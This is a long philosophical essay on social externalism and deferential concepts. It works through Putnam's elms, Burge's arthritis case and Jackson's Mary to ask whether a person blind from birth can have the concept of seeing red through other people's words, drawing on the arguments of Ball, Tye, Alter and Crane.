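# Deferential concepts of color and of seeing red

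## How the meaning of a person's words can depend on other people

A deferential concept is one that a person has at least partly because she lets other people's use of a word settle what her own use applies to. Most people who talk about elms, quarks or arthritis know little about them, and some of what they believe is false. Yet when such a person says that the elms in the park are dying, she is still talking about elms, and she seems to be thinking about them too. Since the 1970s many philosophers have explained this by her membership in a community of speakers, some of whom can recognize elms. They call the underlying view social externalism. As Alter words it in *Social Externalism and the Knowledge Argument*, a person can possess a concept partly in virtue of her relations to her linguistic community, and not solely in virtue of her intrinsic properties.

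Philosophers dispute how far the meaning of a person's words can depend on other people. Color is a hard case, and seeing color is a harder one. A person blind from birth can hear the word "red" all her life, use it in many true sentences, and learn a good deal about what happens in sighted people when they look at tomatoes. Philosophers who agree about elms disagree about whether this gives her the sighted person's concept of seeing red.

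### Concepts and conceptions

A concept is a component of a thought. The belief that dogs bark and the hope that the dog will come home share the concept DOG (philosophers often write the names of concepts in capitals). Two people who both believe that dogs bark also share that concept. A conception is the set of beliefs that a thinker associates with a concept. In *There Are No Phenomenal Concepts*, Ball (2009) gives the example of his own conception of dogs, that they are furry, four-legged animals of a certain shape and size that people typically keep as pets. A vet's conception is much richer, and a small child's may be odd in many ways, but Ball, the vet and the child can all think that the dog is hungry.

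Two different concepts can also pick out the same thing. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are both names for Venus, but someone who does not know this can believe that Hesperus is a planet while doubting that Phosphorus is. Ball, like most people in this debate, counts two thoughts as different when a person can rationally take conflicting attitudes to them at the same time. By this test, HESPERUS and PHOSPHORUS are different concepts. Similarly, a blind person and a sighted person might both think about red, but with different concepts.

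On Ball's view, a person has a concept if she can use it in her thoughts, even if she can't define it or recognize what falls under it. This almost empty-sounding condition usefully shifts the difficulty to explaining why she is using one concept rather than another. If someone's beliefs about elms would fit beeches just as well, what makes ELM, rather than BEECH, the concept she is using?

### Elms, beeches and the division of linguistic labor

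The American philosopher Hilary Putnam used himself as an example. He could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still applied to elms and his word "beech" to beeches, just as anyone else's did. Nothing he knew about the two trees accounted for this difference in what the words applied to.

Putnam argued against two assumptions that he found in nearly all earlier theories of meaning. The first is that knowing what a word means is just being in a certain psychological state, one that doesn't depend on the existence of anything besides the person. The second is that the meaning of a word determines its extension, which is the set of things the word is true of. Together they imply that two speakers in the same psychological state must be talking about the same things. To show otherwise, Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth, which is like Earth down to its inhabitants, except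 that the words "elm" and "beech" are switched. Putnam's exact copy there has the same thoughts running through his head and the same feelings, but he means beech when he says "elm". Since nothing inside the two men differs, the difference in meaning must come from outside them.

(Putnam put this by saying that his concept of an elm was the same as his concept of a beech. By "concept" he meant something in the individual speaker's head. In the terms introduced above, his *conceptions* of the two trees were the same, and his concepts were different.)

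The meaning of a person's words can depend on something outside that person, a division of linguistic labor. Many people who wear or sell gold could not tell it from a good fake. They need the word "gold," but only the people who test the metal need a way of recognizing it, and the rest rely on them. Putnam hypothesized that every linguistic community has at least some terms like this. Only some of the speakers who acquire such a term know the criteria for applying it, and everyone else's use depends on structured cooperation with them. He meant this as an empirical claim for sociolinguists to check, and he did not think it covered every word. "Chair" involves no such division, and "water" involved none before there was chemistry. But he thought many words are more like a steamship, which takes a crew to operate, than a hammer, which one person can use.

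A speaker who relies on others for the meaning of a word still has to know something. Putnam imagined a man who knows only that tigers are physical objects, and who points to a snowball and asks whether it is a tiger. His word "tiger" may apply to tigers, thanks to the community around him, but nobody would say that he had acquired it. On Putnam's account, to acquire a word a speaker must be connected to the world and to other speakers in the right way, and his use of the word must also be acceptable to them. For that he needs the stereotype, a conventional idea of what the thing is like, which may be inaccurate. The stereotype of a tiger includes stripes, though an albino tiger is still a tiger. The stereotype of an elm is only that of a common deciduous tree, and the stereotype of molybdenum may be only that it is a metal. How much a speaker must know depends on the word and the community.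 English speakers must know roughly what tigers look like but need not know what elms look like. Putnam imagined a tribe in which anyone who could not tell elms from beeches would count as not knowing the words for them.

Sighted people ordinarily treat a blind speaker as able to acquire the word "red". Someone who hears a blind woman remark that blood is red does not react as he would to the man with the snowball. If the minimum for "red" included being able to pick out red things by sight, she could never acquire the word, however much she deferred. This suggests that a blind person can meet the minimum for the color word: knowing that red is a color, that blood and ripe tomatoes are red, and perhaps that red is nearer to orange than to green. The minimum for "seeing red" is much less clear, since ordinary speakers seldom have occasion to enforce one.

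### Arthritis in the thigh

Tyler Burge (1979) extended Putnam's conclusion from what words mean to what people think. His argument in *Individualism and the mental* is about a single patient and has three steps.

The patient is rational, generally competent in English, and has many beliefs about arthritis, most of them true. He correctly believes that he has had it for years, that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, that stiff joints are a symptom of it, and that having it is better than having liver cancer. He also believes that it has spread to his thigh, and he tells his doctor so. The doctor replies that this cannot be right, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, as he could have learned from any dictionary. The patient is surprised, gives up the belief, and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

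In the second step, Burge imagines the patient living the same life in a different community. From birth until he speaks to the doctor, he has the same body, diseases, sensory input and dispositions, and he hears and says the same words at the same times. Burge says explicitly that his experience is the same too, including his pains, visual fields and images. But physicians, lexicographers and informed laymen in this community also apply "arthritis" to various rheumatoid ailments outside the joints, so what was a misuse of the word is now standard use.

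The third step is to interpret that imagined situation. There the word "arthritis" does not mean arthritis, the patient has no other word that does, and it is hard to see how he could have picked up the notion. So he does not believe that he has arthritis in his thigh, that he has had it for years, or that his father had it. He uses the same sentences to express other beliefs, and the one about his thigh may well be true. His thoughts differ from the actual patient's, although everything about him, considered apart from his community, is the same. Burge adds that the patient could drop dead as soon as he had voiced his fear, so the difference does not depend on his being corrected.

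A critic can accept the story but interpret it differently. Perhaps the actual patient did not have the concept ARTHRITIS before the doctor spoke, but had a private concept, THARTHRITIS, which covers an ailment of both joints and thighs, and was mistaken about which word other people use for it. His belief about his thigh would then have been true all along, and he would have been wrong only about English. Ball finds three replies in Burge. First, a man who has THARTHRITIS may also have ARTHRITIS, so the critic has not yet shown that the patient lacks it. Second, the patient and his doctor can agree, before any correction, that he has arthritis in his ankles, and he and a doctor who speaks only Chinese can agree that arthritis is a disease. They could not share these beliefs if he had only a private concept. The third reply, which Ball thinks is the most important, concerns how the patient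 responds to the correction. A man who had merely got a word wrong should protest that he was right about his thigh and that the doctor is quibbling, but Burge's patient concedes that he was mistaken about his illness.

The last reply is the strongest because it rests on how people really respond when a doctor or a botanist corrects them. For the same reason, the case for attributing the concept ARTHRITIS to the patient would be much weaker if he had shrugged and said that this was simply how *he* used the word. Ball does not present the replies as a proof, since he thinks they make the critic's reading implausible but not incoherent. They also concern only competent speakers, and Ball allows that very young children or extremely confused people may have no determinate belief to attribute.

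Burge's thought experiment is easily confused with Putnam's Twin Earth case. On Twin Earth, the liquid in the lakes and rivers looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst but has a different chemical make-up, which Putnam abbreviates to XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet knows any chemistry, so an Earthling and his twin may have all the same beliefs about what they call "water", yet the Earthling is talking about H2O and his twin about XYZ. There are no experts to defer to, and what each man's word refers to depends on the stuff he and his neighbors have been pointing at. In the arthritis case, by contrast, the patient's diseases are the same in both situations and only other people's usage varies. Burge and Muñoz-Suárez (2014), in *Interview With Tyler Burge*, include both kinds of dependence when they describe mental kinds as depending on relations to the physical "or in some cases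 social" environment.

A sighted child can learn "red" from samples that someone points out to her, much as Putnam supposes people learn "water". A blind child can hold a tomato, but touch does not single out its color from its shape or ripeness. If she has a concept of red at all, it must refer to the color largely through her reliance on other speakers rather than on samples.

### Red, seeing red, and what it is like

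Someone who uses the word "red" deferentially might be thinking about any of three things, and the case for deference is stronger for some of them than for others.

The color red is a property of surfaces. Suppose a man calls certain orange cushions red, and when his friends object, he looks again and takes it back. Ball treats this as a close parallel to the arthritis case, which seems right, because anyone can inspect the cushions, the community has a settled practice of sorting things by color, and the man wants to use the word in line with that practice. A blind woman who asks a shop assistant whether a scarf is red, and relies on the answer, defers to others as most people do about what is gold. Unlike the man, she has never seen a sample, but that doesn't seem to stop her from talking about red, since few people who talk about molybdenum have knowingly seen any.

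Seeing red is a state of a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* gives the example of someone who has lived without color and believes, on her friends' word, that the sky appears blue to normal perceivers. She could believe in the same way that a ripe tomato puts them in the state of seeing red. Her concept of that state has something to refer to, because the state has causes and effects that others can study: light of certain wavelengths reaches the eye, and the person says "red" and sorts the tomato with the strawberries. But the state can't be shown to others as a cushion can, and it is less clear than with gold whether the perceiver or the vision scientist should have the final word about it.

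Deference is hardest to accept when the concept is of what it is like to see red, meaning how seeing red appears to the person doing it. An old thought experiment, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism*, shows why. A person has a twin who matches them in every physical and functional respect, but the twin's experience of a ripe tomato resembles the person's experience of a ripe zucchini. Both call the tomato red and the zucchini green, and they would agree in every conversation about color. If such a pair is conceivable, a community could agree completely in its use of "red" without settling what seeing red is like for any one member. A newcomer who deferred to that use might then not acquire any definite concept of what seeing red is like.

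People can still defer to others about concepts of experience. Ball points out that a surprising number of people believe nausea is a kind of pain, and that many of them would drop the belief if someone corrected them. They seem to be wrong about pain, as the patient was wrong about arthritis, rather than using a private concept that covers both feelings. But these people have felt both pain and nausea. Correction moves the boundary of a concept they could have got from their own experience, whereas a person blind from birth would have to get all of hers from other people.

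### Mary and the knowledge argument

The best-known case of someone who knows about color without having seen it comes from the philosopher Frank Jackson's *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982). Jackson described a brilliant scientist called Mary who has to investigate the world from a black-and-white room through a black-and-white television monitor. She specializes in the neurophysiology of vision, and she acquires all the physical information there is about what goes on when people see ripe tomatoes or the sky and use words like "red" and "blue". It seemed obvious to Jackson that she would learn something when she left the room or was given a color television.

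From this he drew an argument against physicalism, the doctrine that the world is entirely physical. Its tidiest form is in Jackson (1986), in *What Mary Didn't Know*:

1. Before her release Mary knows everything physical there is to know about other people.
2. Her knowledge of other people is still incomplete at that point, since she finds out something further about them when she gets out.
3. Therefore there are truths about other people that escape the physical account.

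Jackson stressed that the knowledge Mary lacks in the room is about other people. Her own experience of red begins when she leaves, so before that there were no facts about it for her to miss. When she sees her first tomato, she realizes how "impoverished" her conception of other people's mental life had been. Jackson also conceded that black-and-white lectures could tell her something about the qualities of color experience, though he denied that they could tell her everything. She could learn from them, for instance, that the experience people call "yellow" differs from the one they call "blue" nearly as much as white does from black.

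Jackson no longer accepts the argument. He changed his mind in the late 1990s, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he allows that much of the world's intrinsic nature may be beyond human knowledge, but denies that this gives any reason to think Mary learns something new about how things are. Other philosophers still defend the argument, and those who reject it mostly disagree about where it goes wrong.

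For the question of deference, what Mary lacks in her room matters more than whether physicalism is true. She might have the concept of seeing red, borrowed from the people on her monitor, and lack only a piece of knowledge, just as someone can have every concept needed to ask how many moons Neptune has without knowing the answer. She might have the concept but grasp it poorly. Or she might lack the concept, in which case her sentences about seeing red express different thoughts from those that someone who has seen red would express with them.

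The British empiricists held the strictest of these positions long before the Mary thought experiment. Locke thought it impossible for anyone to "frame the idea of a scent he had never smelt", and Hume wrote that "A blind man can form no notion of colours". Ball quotes both as precursors of the view he attacks. Hume argued that every idea is a copy of some earlier impression, and he challenged doubters to produce an idea that was not. He used the blind man as evidence, since a person who lacks a sense also lacks the ideas that depend on it. On this principle, a blind man who learns a color word from his neighbors has no idea of color to attach to it, however well he uses the word in conversation.

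Later writers were not always so strict about hearsay. In 1925 C. D. Broad imagined an archangel with unlimited mathematical skill who could perceive the microscopic structure of ammonia. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Broad wrote that the archangel could not know that ammonia has its peculiar smell "unless someone told him so or he had smelled it for himself". Broad thus allows being told as an alternative to smelling, but he does not spell out what the archangel would grasp on being told. Paul Meehl came closer to the present subject in 1966 with a man blind from birth who has complete neurophysiological knowledge and yet, intuitively, does not know what red looks like. Meehl's intuition concerns the man's knowledge and leaves open which concepts he has.

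People blind from birth talk about color with sighted people from childhood on. Do they have the concept of seeing red by deferring to those who see, or only some other concept that they use in its place? A language model trained on text alone has encountered color only through what people have written about it. Can it have the concept in the same way, and does anything it does with the word "red" amount to deferring to anyone? A further question concerns higher-order thought theory, according to which a mental state is conscious when the person in it has a thought that she is in that state. Such a thought needs some concept of the state. If a person had the concept of seeing red only by deference, could a thought containing it determine how her own seeing of red appears to her?

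## The view that the concept of seeing red can be had by deference alone

In 2009 Derek Ball and Michael Tye each published an argument that Mary already has the concept of seeing red in her black-and-white room, because she can get it from the words of people who see red. Ball's version appeared in the journal *Mind* and Tye's in his book *Consciousness Revisited*. In *Tye's new take on the puzzles of consciousness*, Alter describes the two arguments as essentially the same.

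Tye changed his mind about this. In 1995 he wrote that nobody could have a phenomenal concept, as philosophers call these concepts of experience, without having been in the states it applies to. In *A Theory of Phenomenal Concepts* (2003), he added that people without such concepts would be "blind" to how their experiences feel, much as a child who can't yet count would fail to notice that a plate holds exactly four candies.

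### What Ball denies

The title *There Are No Phenomenal Concepts* makes it sound as if people had no concepts of their experiences. Ball thinks that they have plenty. He denies only that any of these concepts is closed to people who haven't had the experience. His Phenomenal Concepts Criterion states what a concept C would have to be like to count as phenomenal:

1. There is a type of experience, *e*, and a property, *p*, such that particular experiences belong to *e* because of how they relate to *p*.
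2. C refers to *p*.
3. Normally, a human being who has never had an experience of type *e* cannot possess C.

Ball words the first two clauses indirectly so that they cover two groups of philosophers. Some think a phenomenal concept refers to a quality of the experience itself. For them, the relation in the first clause is that the experience has the quality. Others, such as Gilbert Harman and the earlier Tye, think it refers to a property that objects appear to have, such as the redness of a tomato. For them, the relation is probably that the experience represents the property. Ball also words his examples to suit both groups, so a reader has to check at each step whether a point about the color red also holds for the experience of seeing it.

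The word "normally" in the third clause allows for some odd cases. Tye had granted that brain surgery or a miracle might give someone a phenomenal concept, and other philosophers make exceptions for creatures born with such concepts, or for a shade of blue that someone has never seen. Ball does not need to rule these out, since he is stating a necessary condition, not a definition.

He quotes Tye, Harman, David Papineau, Scott Sturgeon and Ned Block, who all accept the criterion or something close to it. Harman argues that a person with the full concept of something's being red must be disposed to apply it as an immediate result of seeing something red, and a blind person has no such disposition. The leading theories of phenomenal concepts also support the criterion. On Brian Loar's theory, people refer to a quality of experience by being able to recognize it, and they normally can't recognize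 a quality they have never experienced. On Block's theory, they refer to it using a sample, which they can get only by having the experience.

These philosophers also had a use for the criterion. A physicalist can say that Mary knew all the facts while still in her room and that on her release she comes to think of one of them with a new concept, much as someone might know that Mark Twain was a writer before knowing it under the name "Samuel Clemens". This reply works only if she could not have had the concept earlier. Ball, who is sympathetic to physicalism, argues that Jackson's argument against it needs the same assumption, so that both the argument and the usual reply fail if Mary has the concept all along.

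### Putting the concept into words

When Mary sees her first tomato, she might say, "That is what it's like to see red." The sentence seems to express what she learns. If learning it takes a phenomenal concept, some word or phrase in the sentence must express that concept, but defenders of phenomenal concepts disagree about which. "That" is a poor candidate if it just refers to whatever the speaker is attending to, since Mary could already attend to her experiences of black and white. Ball picks "red" so that he has a definite target, and calls the supposed concept RED-P. He thinks the argument would work the same way for the other candidates.

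Mary can use the word "red" in her room too. She can say, and seems to believe, that:

- ripe tomatoes typically cause experiences of red;
- what it's like to see red is closer to what it's like to see black than to what it's like to hear a trumpet;
- no number is what it's like to see red;
- seeing red is a phenomenal state.

Mary can also attend to an experience of gray and think that *that* is not what it's like to see red. Alter wonders whether her science lectures would give her the words she needs, because a completed physical science might have no terms for color experience. But this is a difficulty only if Mary learns everything from lectures. She could learn the words by talking to people outside, as a blind child learns them from her family.

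If RED-P exists, sighted people express it when they use these sentences, and Mary, who has never seen red, must be expressing some other concept. The obvious reason to think so is that her concept, unlike theirs, was not caused by experiences of red, brings up no images of red, and doesn't help her recognize red things. Ball points out that Putnam's concept of a beech differs from a botanist's in the same ways, and it would be a mistake to infer that Putnam lacked BEECH.

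A defender of phenomenal concepts can reply that BEECH is a bad comparison because no public word expresses a phenomenal concept. Block argues for this from the possibility that people who use color words alike have different color experiences. If they do, nobody is more entitled than anyone else to say that "red" stands for *his* experience of tomatoes. And "red" can't stand for a different experience for each speaker, since it belongs to a common language. If no public word expresses a phenomenal concept, nobody can acquire one by deferring to others.

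Ball answers that anyone who has the concept could make up a word for it. Once Mary has seen her tomato, she could stipulate that "red-p" expresses the concept she has just expressed with "that". Other people could then learn "red-p" from her. Block himself introduces "Q" for the property of feeling like the pain he has as he writes, and he means it to express a phenomenal concept. Ball imagines a reader of Block's who has never felt pain. She could form beliefs about Q, express one of them as "Q is painful", and defer to Block about what "Q" applies to. We would naturally say that she believes that Q is painful, and such a belief is typically enough for having the concept.

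A made-up word also avoids the problem of varying experiences, because someone who defers to Block alone about "Q" picks out the feeling that Block had. But the reader may still have a different concept of that feeling, such as THE FEELING THAT BLOCK CALLS "Q". Ball therefore needs a reason to think that the reader and Mary are like the arthritis patient, who had the ordinary concept rather than a substitute for it.

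### Correction about shades and about experiences

To show that people also defer about concepts of experience, Ball looks for mistakes like the arthritis patient's. He starts with people who call some orange things red. Burge says, in a passage quoted in Elpidorou's *Are Phenomenal Concepts Perspectival?*, that these people don't change their minds after a second look but do "give in when other speakers confidently correct them in unison".

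These are mistakes about the color of objects, and a defender of phenomenal concepts could say that they are irrelevant to concepts of experience. Ball therefore adds the example of people who count nausea as a kind of pain, and that of philosophers who deny that there are any experiences. If these philosophers are consistent, they never apply the concept of an experience to anything, so their conception of experience is about as inaccurate as it could be. But their opponents take them to be disagreeing, which they could not do without having the concept.

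Tye goes further and connects mistakes about colors with mistakes about experiences. Suppose a woman calls an orange scarf red and thinks she is having the sort of experience people have when they see red. A friend convinces her that the scarf is orange. If she thinks her eyes and the light are normal, she should also accept that she was wrong about her experience. Tye considers it "deeply irrational" to accept the first correction and refuse the second. So on his view, anyone who defers about shades should also defer about experiences. A critic could reply that the woman only misdescribed her experience and knew how the scarf looked to her.

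Tye infers that people can have a concept of an experience even if they only partly understand the concept. He concludes that they can have it without having had the experience, just as they can have the concepts GOLD or BEECH without any particular experience. He grants that nobody fully understands the word "red" without grasping what it is like to see red, but he holds that people often think with concepts they don't fully understand.

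Elpidorou accepts that people misapply their concepts of experience but objects to the last step. He imagines Abby, who has only ever seen blue, green and orange. She looks at something closer to red than to orange and says that this is what it's like to see orange. She has stretched the concept of an experience she has already had. In a second version, Abby has heard that red is a deeper version of orange, and she looks at something more orange than red and says that this is what it's like to see red. If she is misapplying the concept of seeing red, she must have it, but her mistake does not show how she got it.

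This objection seems right, because the people in these examples have all had the experiences in question, unlike a person blind from birth. The case for deference alone therefore depends on what Ball says about Mary.

### Three arguments about Mary

Ball has three arguments that Mary has the ordinary concept, each modeled on one of Burge's.

Ball begins with what Mary can say about her own past. In her room she thinks, "I don't know what it's like to see red." Later she thinks, "I know what it's like to see red." The first thought seems to be the negation of the second, which it could not be if the two contained different concepts. A defender of phenomenal concepts might compare them to "I don't know that Hesperus is bright" and "I know that Phosphorus is bright". These sound opposed to someone who knows that both names refer to Venus, but they are not. Ball replies that Mary could also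 truly say, "I used to wonder what it's like to see red, but now I know." The words left out after "know" are "what it's like to see red", and they must mean what they meant earlier in the sentence. By contrast, a man who once had only the concept HESPERUS and wondered whether Hesperus was bright could not truly say, after learning about Phosphorus, "I used to wonder whether Phosphorus is bright, but now I know."

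This is good evidence that Mary had a single concept of seeing red both when she was wondering and when she knew. It doesn't rule out that she gained a second concept on her release, because an answer can contain a concept that the question did not. Someone might say "I used to wonder who sent this letter, but now I know" even if she had never heard of the sender before she found out. In the same way, Mary's question might contain only concepts that she always had, while "that", in "That is what it's like to see red", expresses a new one. So Ball's choice of "red" as the word for the phenomenal concept does matter to this argument. But the argument still supports the claim that a blind person can share a concept of seeing red with sighted people, since she can use the same words to wonder what it's like to see red.

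The next argument is that Mary and a sighted friend can both believe that ripe tomatoes cause experiences of red, which they couldn't do if the friend had only RED-P and Mary had only some other concept. A defender of phenomenal concepts can reply that sighted people have both concepts, and so can share Mary's thoughts while also having thoughts that she can't have. But then the friend could mean either of two things whenever she said that tomatoes cause experiences of red, and Ball says that we are not aware of having two sets of thoughts. He adds that one reason to think thoughts are made up of concepts is that this helps explain how people reason. If a person had two concepts that necessarily applied to the same things, and couldn't tell them apart, the difference between them would not explain anything about her reasoning. And even if sighted people did have two concepts, it would not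 follow that Mary had only one.

People blind from birth talk about color with sighted people all their lives and seem to agree with them about much of it, so this argument applies more directly to blind people than the other arguments do. Its weak point is the appeal to introspection, because people who use one word for two closely related concepts might well not notice that they have two.

Finally, Ball considers how much Mary would learn on her release. She already has many beliefs about color experience in her room, and if she gets a new concept when she leaves, she gains a new belief to match each of them, including the belief that what it's like to see red is not a number. But she would not be surprised to discover this. A defender might reply that she already knew that sighted people have some concept that they express with "red", and that it doesn't refer to a number. Ball thinks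 this explanation would also imply that Mary shouldn't be surprised by what it's like to see red, since she already knew that there is something it is like to experience whatever the concept refers to. Yet she would be surprised to find that *that* is what it's like to see red.

This is the least convincing of the three arguments, because people can gain many beliefs without being surprised by any of them. Someone who learns that Hesperus is also called "Phosphorus" may come to believe that Phosphorus is bright, that Phosphorus is a planet, and likewise for everything else she believed about Hesperus. Ball follows his opponents in counting these as new beliefs, so he can't object just because there would be a lot of them.

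Ball accepts that a defender of phenomenal concepts could reply that our concepts are more finely divided than we thought. But Burge's critic could say the same about arthritis, and Ball concludes that the reply works in both cases or in neither. His argument therefore has little force against someone who never accepted Burge's account of the patient, but anyone who does accept it has to explain why Mary is different.

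### Lonely Mary

David Chalmers and an anonymous referee suggested to Ball that his opponents could weaken their view and say that someone who has never seen red can have the concept, but only by deference, while having it fully or independently requires the experience. The appeal to mastery of a concept, which Alter has since defended, grows out of this suggestion. In response, Ball discusses Lonely Mary, who is like Mary except that she has no linguistic community and has worked out all her science on her own. If people without the experience can have the concept only by deference, then Lonely Mary can't have it, because she has nobody to defer to. She might know every physical fact and still be unable to think certain thoughts about color experience, which would seem to revive Jackson's argument.

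Ball has two answers. First, even if Lonely Mary did lack the concept, this would not explain why the original Mary, who has people to defer to, still seems to discover something. Second, Lonely Mary can have the concept. People can introduce a concept by describing what it refers to, especially in science. Someone living in complete isolation could introduce WATER as a concept of the substance made of H2O molecules, and she could share many of our beliefs about water without knowing enough chemistry to work out what it looks like. Similarly, Lonely Mary knows that people in brain state R have some experience, although she has never been in R herself. She can stipulate that "Q" refers to what it's like to be in R. If R is the brain state of people who are seeing red, she now has a concept of what it's like to see red, and she has not deferred to anyone.

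If this is right, deference is only one way to have the concept without the experience. A blind neuroscientist who knew enough about the brain could introduce the concept for herself, just as a physicist can introduce a concept of a particle that nobody has yet detected.

It is less clear that Lonely Mary has the same concept as sighted people. Her word "Q" refers to the right thing, but different concepts can refer to the same thing, as the concepts of Hesperus and Phosphorus do. A sighted scientist who had not yet found out what R does could be sure that she knew what it's like to see red but doubt that she knew what it's like to be in R. This suggests two concepts, by a test that Ball uses elsewhere. The original Mary has a better claim to the ordinary concept because, unlike Lonely Mary, she learned her words from sighted people and can agree and disagree with them. Blind people are like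 the original Mary in this respect, so the case for crediting them with the concept does not depend on Lonely Mary.

### What Mary gains if she gains no concept

Ball's view makes it harder to explain what happens when Mary leaves her room. If she has all the concepts she needs, it is not obvious why someone she trusts couldn't simply tell her what she is missing. Burge's patient, after all, can learn what he is missing from his doctor. Ball thinks that it would be ad hoc to say that Mary can't learn from testimony in the same way, just because she has her concepts by deference. Yet she does seem to learn something when she sees the tomato. In his 2009 paper Ball leaves this problem for later work, but he lists several explanations that are open to someone who rejects phenomenal concepts:

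- Mary learns nothing, as Daniel Dennett holds.
- She gains know-how and not knowledge of a fact. This is David Lewis's view.
- She becomes acquainted with something that she previously only knew about, as Earl Conee proposes.
- Her new knowledge is indexical, which means that it depends on words like "this" and "here", whose reference changes with the situation. Terence Horgan and John Perry take this view.

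Martine Nida-Rümelin's Marianna, whom Ball also discusses, helps to explain the indexical option. Marianna grows up like Mary, but when she leaves her room she first enters another with unlabeled splashes of colored paint on the walls. She can attend to her experience of a red splash and ask herself whether *this* is what it's like to see red. Mary can't ask that question in her room, even if she has the concepts SEEING RED and THIS, because she has no experience of red for "this" to refer to.

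In *Consciousness and Conceptual Mastery*, a later reply to Alter, Ball still does not choose among these explanations. He says that physicalists may find it attractive to deny that there is anything Mary doesn't know in her room, but that they would then have to explain why it is so natural for her to say that she never knew what it is like to see red. De Sá Pereira's *In Defense of Type-A Materialism* (2016) does deny that she makes any cognitive discovery. In his view, she gains a new representation of red that is neither cognitive nor conceptual.

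Tye chooses acquaintance. In his sense, a person is acquainted with a thing if she has encountered it in experience, even if she knows no truths about it. He is acquainted with Athens and with the feeling of jealousy, but not with Istanbul, where he has never been. In her room, Mary knows all the physical facts about what it's like to see red, but she doesn't know the thing itself, and nobody can give her that knowledge by telling her more facts.

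Alter raises a dilemma for this account. Either Mary gains information when she becomes acquainted with what it's like to see red, or she doesn't. If she does, Tye still has to explain how that information can be physical, given that she already had all the physical information. If she doesn't, her discovery seems too slight. Alter compares her with Murry, who learns every truth about New York before he goes there, including how it will look to him, partly from a perfect virtual-reality system. When he arrives he becomes acquainted with the city, but unlike Mary he has no reason to be impressed. The first half of the dilemma is a problem for Tye's physicalism and not for his view of concepts, since people often learn new things using concepts they already have.

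Crane (2012), in *Tye on Acquaintance and the Problem of Consciousness*, agrees with Tye that there are no phenomenal concepts, but doubts that acquaintance in Tye's sense exists. Tye says it is knowledge in a perfectly ordinary sense. But someone who knows Athens in the ordinary sense knows some truths about it, could know it better, and still knows it when she is asleep. None of this has to be true of Tye's acquaintance with a shade of red, which he calls complete and perfect, and which may last only as long as he is looking. *What Acquaintance Teaches*, a later paper by Grzankowski and Tye, keeps acquaintance but gives it a smaller role. To know what it's like to see red, Mary has to know a proposition that answers that question, and this knowledge must be suitably related to her acquaintance with red.

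Crane thinks that the ordinary notion of seeing can explain what Mary learns instead. When Mary sees red for the first time, she comes to know that *this* is what it's like to see red. She already had all the concepts involved, but people can't know some truths until they have had certain experiences. By the same reasoning, someone blind from birth can have the concept of seeing red, wonder what it's like, and believe many true things about it. But she can't know the particular truth that a sighted person expresses by attending to her experience of a tomato and saying "this".

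## The view that deference gives the concept but not mastery of it

Suppose Ball is right that a woman blind from birth can get the concept of seeing red just by talking with people who see. She still seems less well placed than they are to think about seeing red. Some philosophers explain this by saying that she has the concept but has not mastered it, much as someone can have the concept of an elm while knowing hardly anything about elms.

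Mark Crimmins took a similar position in 1989, twenty years before Ball and Tye published their arguments. As Ball summarizes it, Crimmins distinguished having an idea from having a concept, and held that blind people can have the idea of red but not the concept. By having an idea he meant roughly what later writers call possessing a concept, and by having the concept he meant roughly mastering it. So, unlike Hume, he thought blind people could think about red, though without fully grasping it.

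His example is the color red. Alter defends the corresponding view about the experience of seeing it.

### Knowing something with and without mastery

Alter grants, for the sake of argument, that Mary can pick up concepts of color experience from people outside her room. He doesn't think this should worry the philosophers Ball was attacking. They can say that someone normally needs the experience to master such a concept, though not to possess it.

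Alter introduces mastery with two people, Joe and Josie. Joe has heard of atoms and molecules, but he can't say what they are, how the two are related or how chemical bonds work. Josie is an expert chemist. Both may know that water is H2O, since Joe may have acquired the concept H2O along with the term, but only Josie knows it under a concept she has mastered. Alter calls Josie's kind of knowledge knowledge-M. He uses knowledge-P for knowledge under concepts that the knower at least possesses, so Josie has both kinds and Joe has only knowledge-P. Alter finds it more natural to say that people mean knowledge-M in some contexts and knowledge-P in others, and he doesn't claim that the word "know" is ambiguous.

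Mastery comes in degrees, and there are borderline cases. Alter defines mastery of a concept of color experience as a grasp comparable to that of ordinary sighted people. This grasp doesn't have to be perfect. Josie might misapply a chemical concept in an unusual case, or be unsure about a sample and ask another expert. So deferring to someone is not the same as lacking mastery. A painter who asks a colleague whether a shade counts as red or orange is deferring, but she grasps both colors as well as anyone. Lonely Mary, who worked out her science with nobody to talk to, defers to no one and still lacks mastery by this standard.

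Alter's other main example concerns prime numbers. Someone who has merely heard people talk about them can have the concept PRIME NUMBER, just as Burge's patient has ARTHRITIS. But she won't be able to deduce that there are infinitely many primes, even if she reasons perfectly in every other respect. Nobody would conclude from her failure that pure reasoning can't establish this truth. If a perfect reasoner who had mastered the concept also failed, that would be strong evidence that it can't. So a person's failure to deduce something is little evidence that it can't be deduced, unless she has mastered the concepts involved.

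### What Mary gains and what a blind speaker lacks

On this account, Mary may already know-P what it is like to see red while she is in her room. When she sees her first red rose, she comes to know-M the same thing. She knows the same facts as before, but her grasp of them has changed.

This gives Alter an answer to Ball's complaint that it would be ad hoc to deny that Mary can learn about red by testimony, when Burge's patient can learn about arthritis from his doctor. Alter says Mary can learn by testimony, but she gets only knowledge-P. He accepts that this makes her different from the patient, who could probably get knowledge-M of every truth about arthritis from other people, except truths about how it feels. The difference doesn't bother him, since he thinks the Mary case was compelling because truths about experience seemed special in this way.

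Tye had anticipated the appeal to mastery and rejected it. He imagined telling the world's leading authority on elms, "That's an elm over there." Both know the same fact, though only the expert has mastered ELM. If Tye later became the leading authority himself and repeated the remark, he would have discovered nothing, because he had known that fact all along. Alter replies with Thomas Nagel's case of a pre-Socratic philosopher who is told that matter is energy. Alter adds that the philosopher knows his informant is reliable, so he comes to know-P that matter is energy. When she later teaches him the physics, he comes to know-M it. Alter thinks we would call this a discovery, and that we should say the same about Mary.

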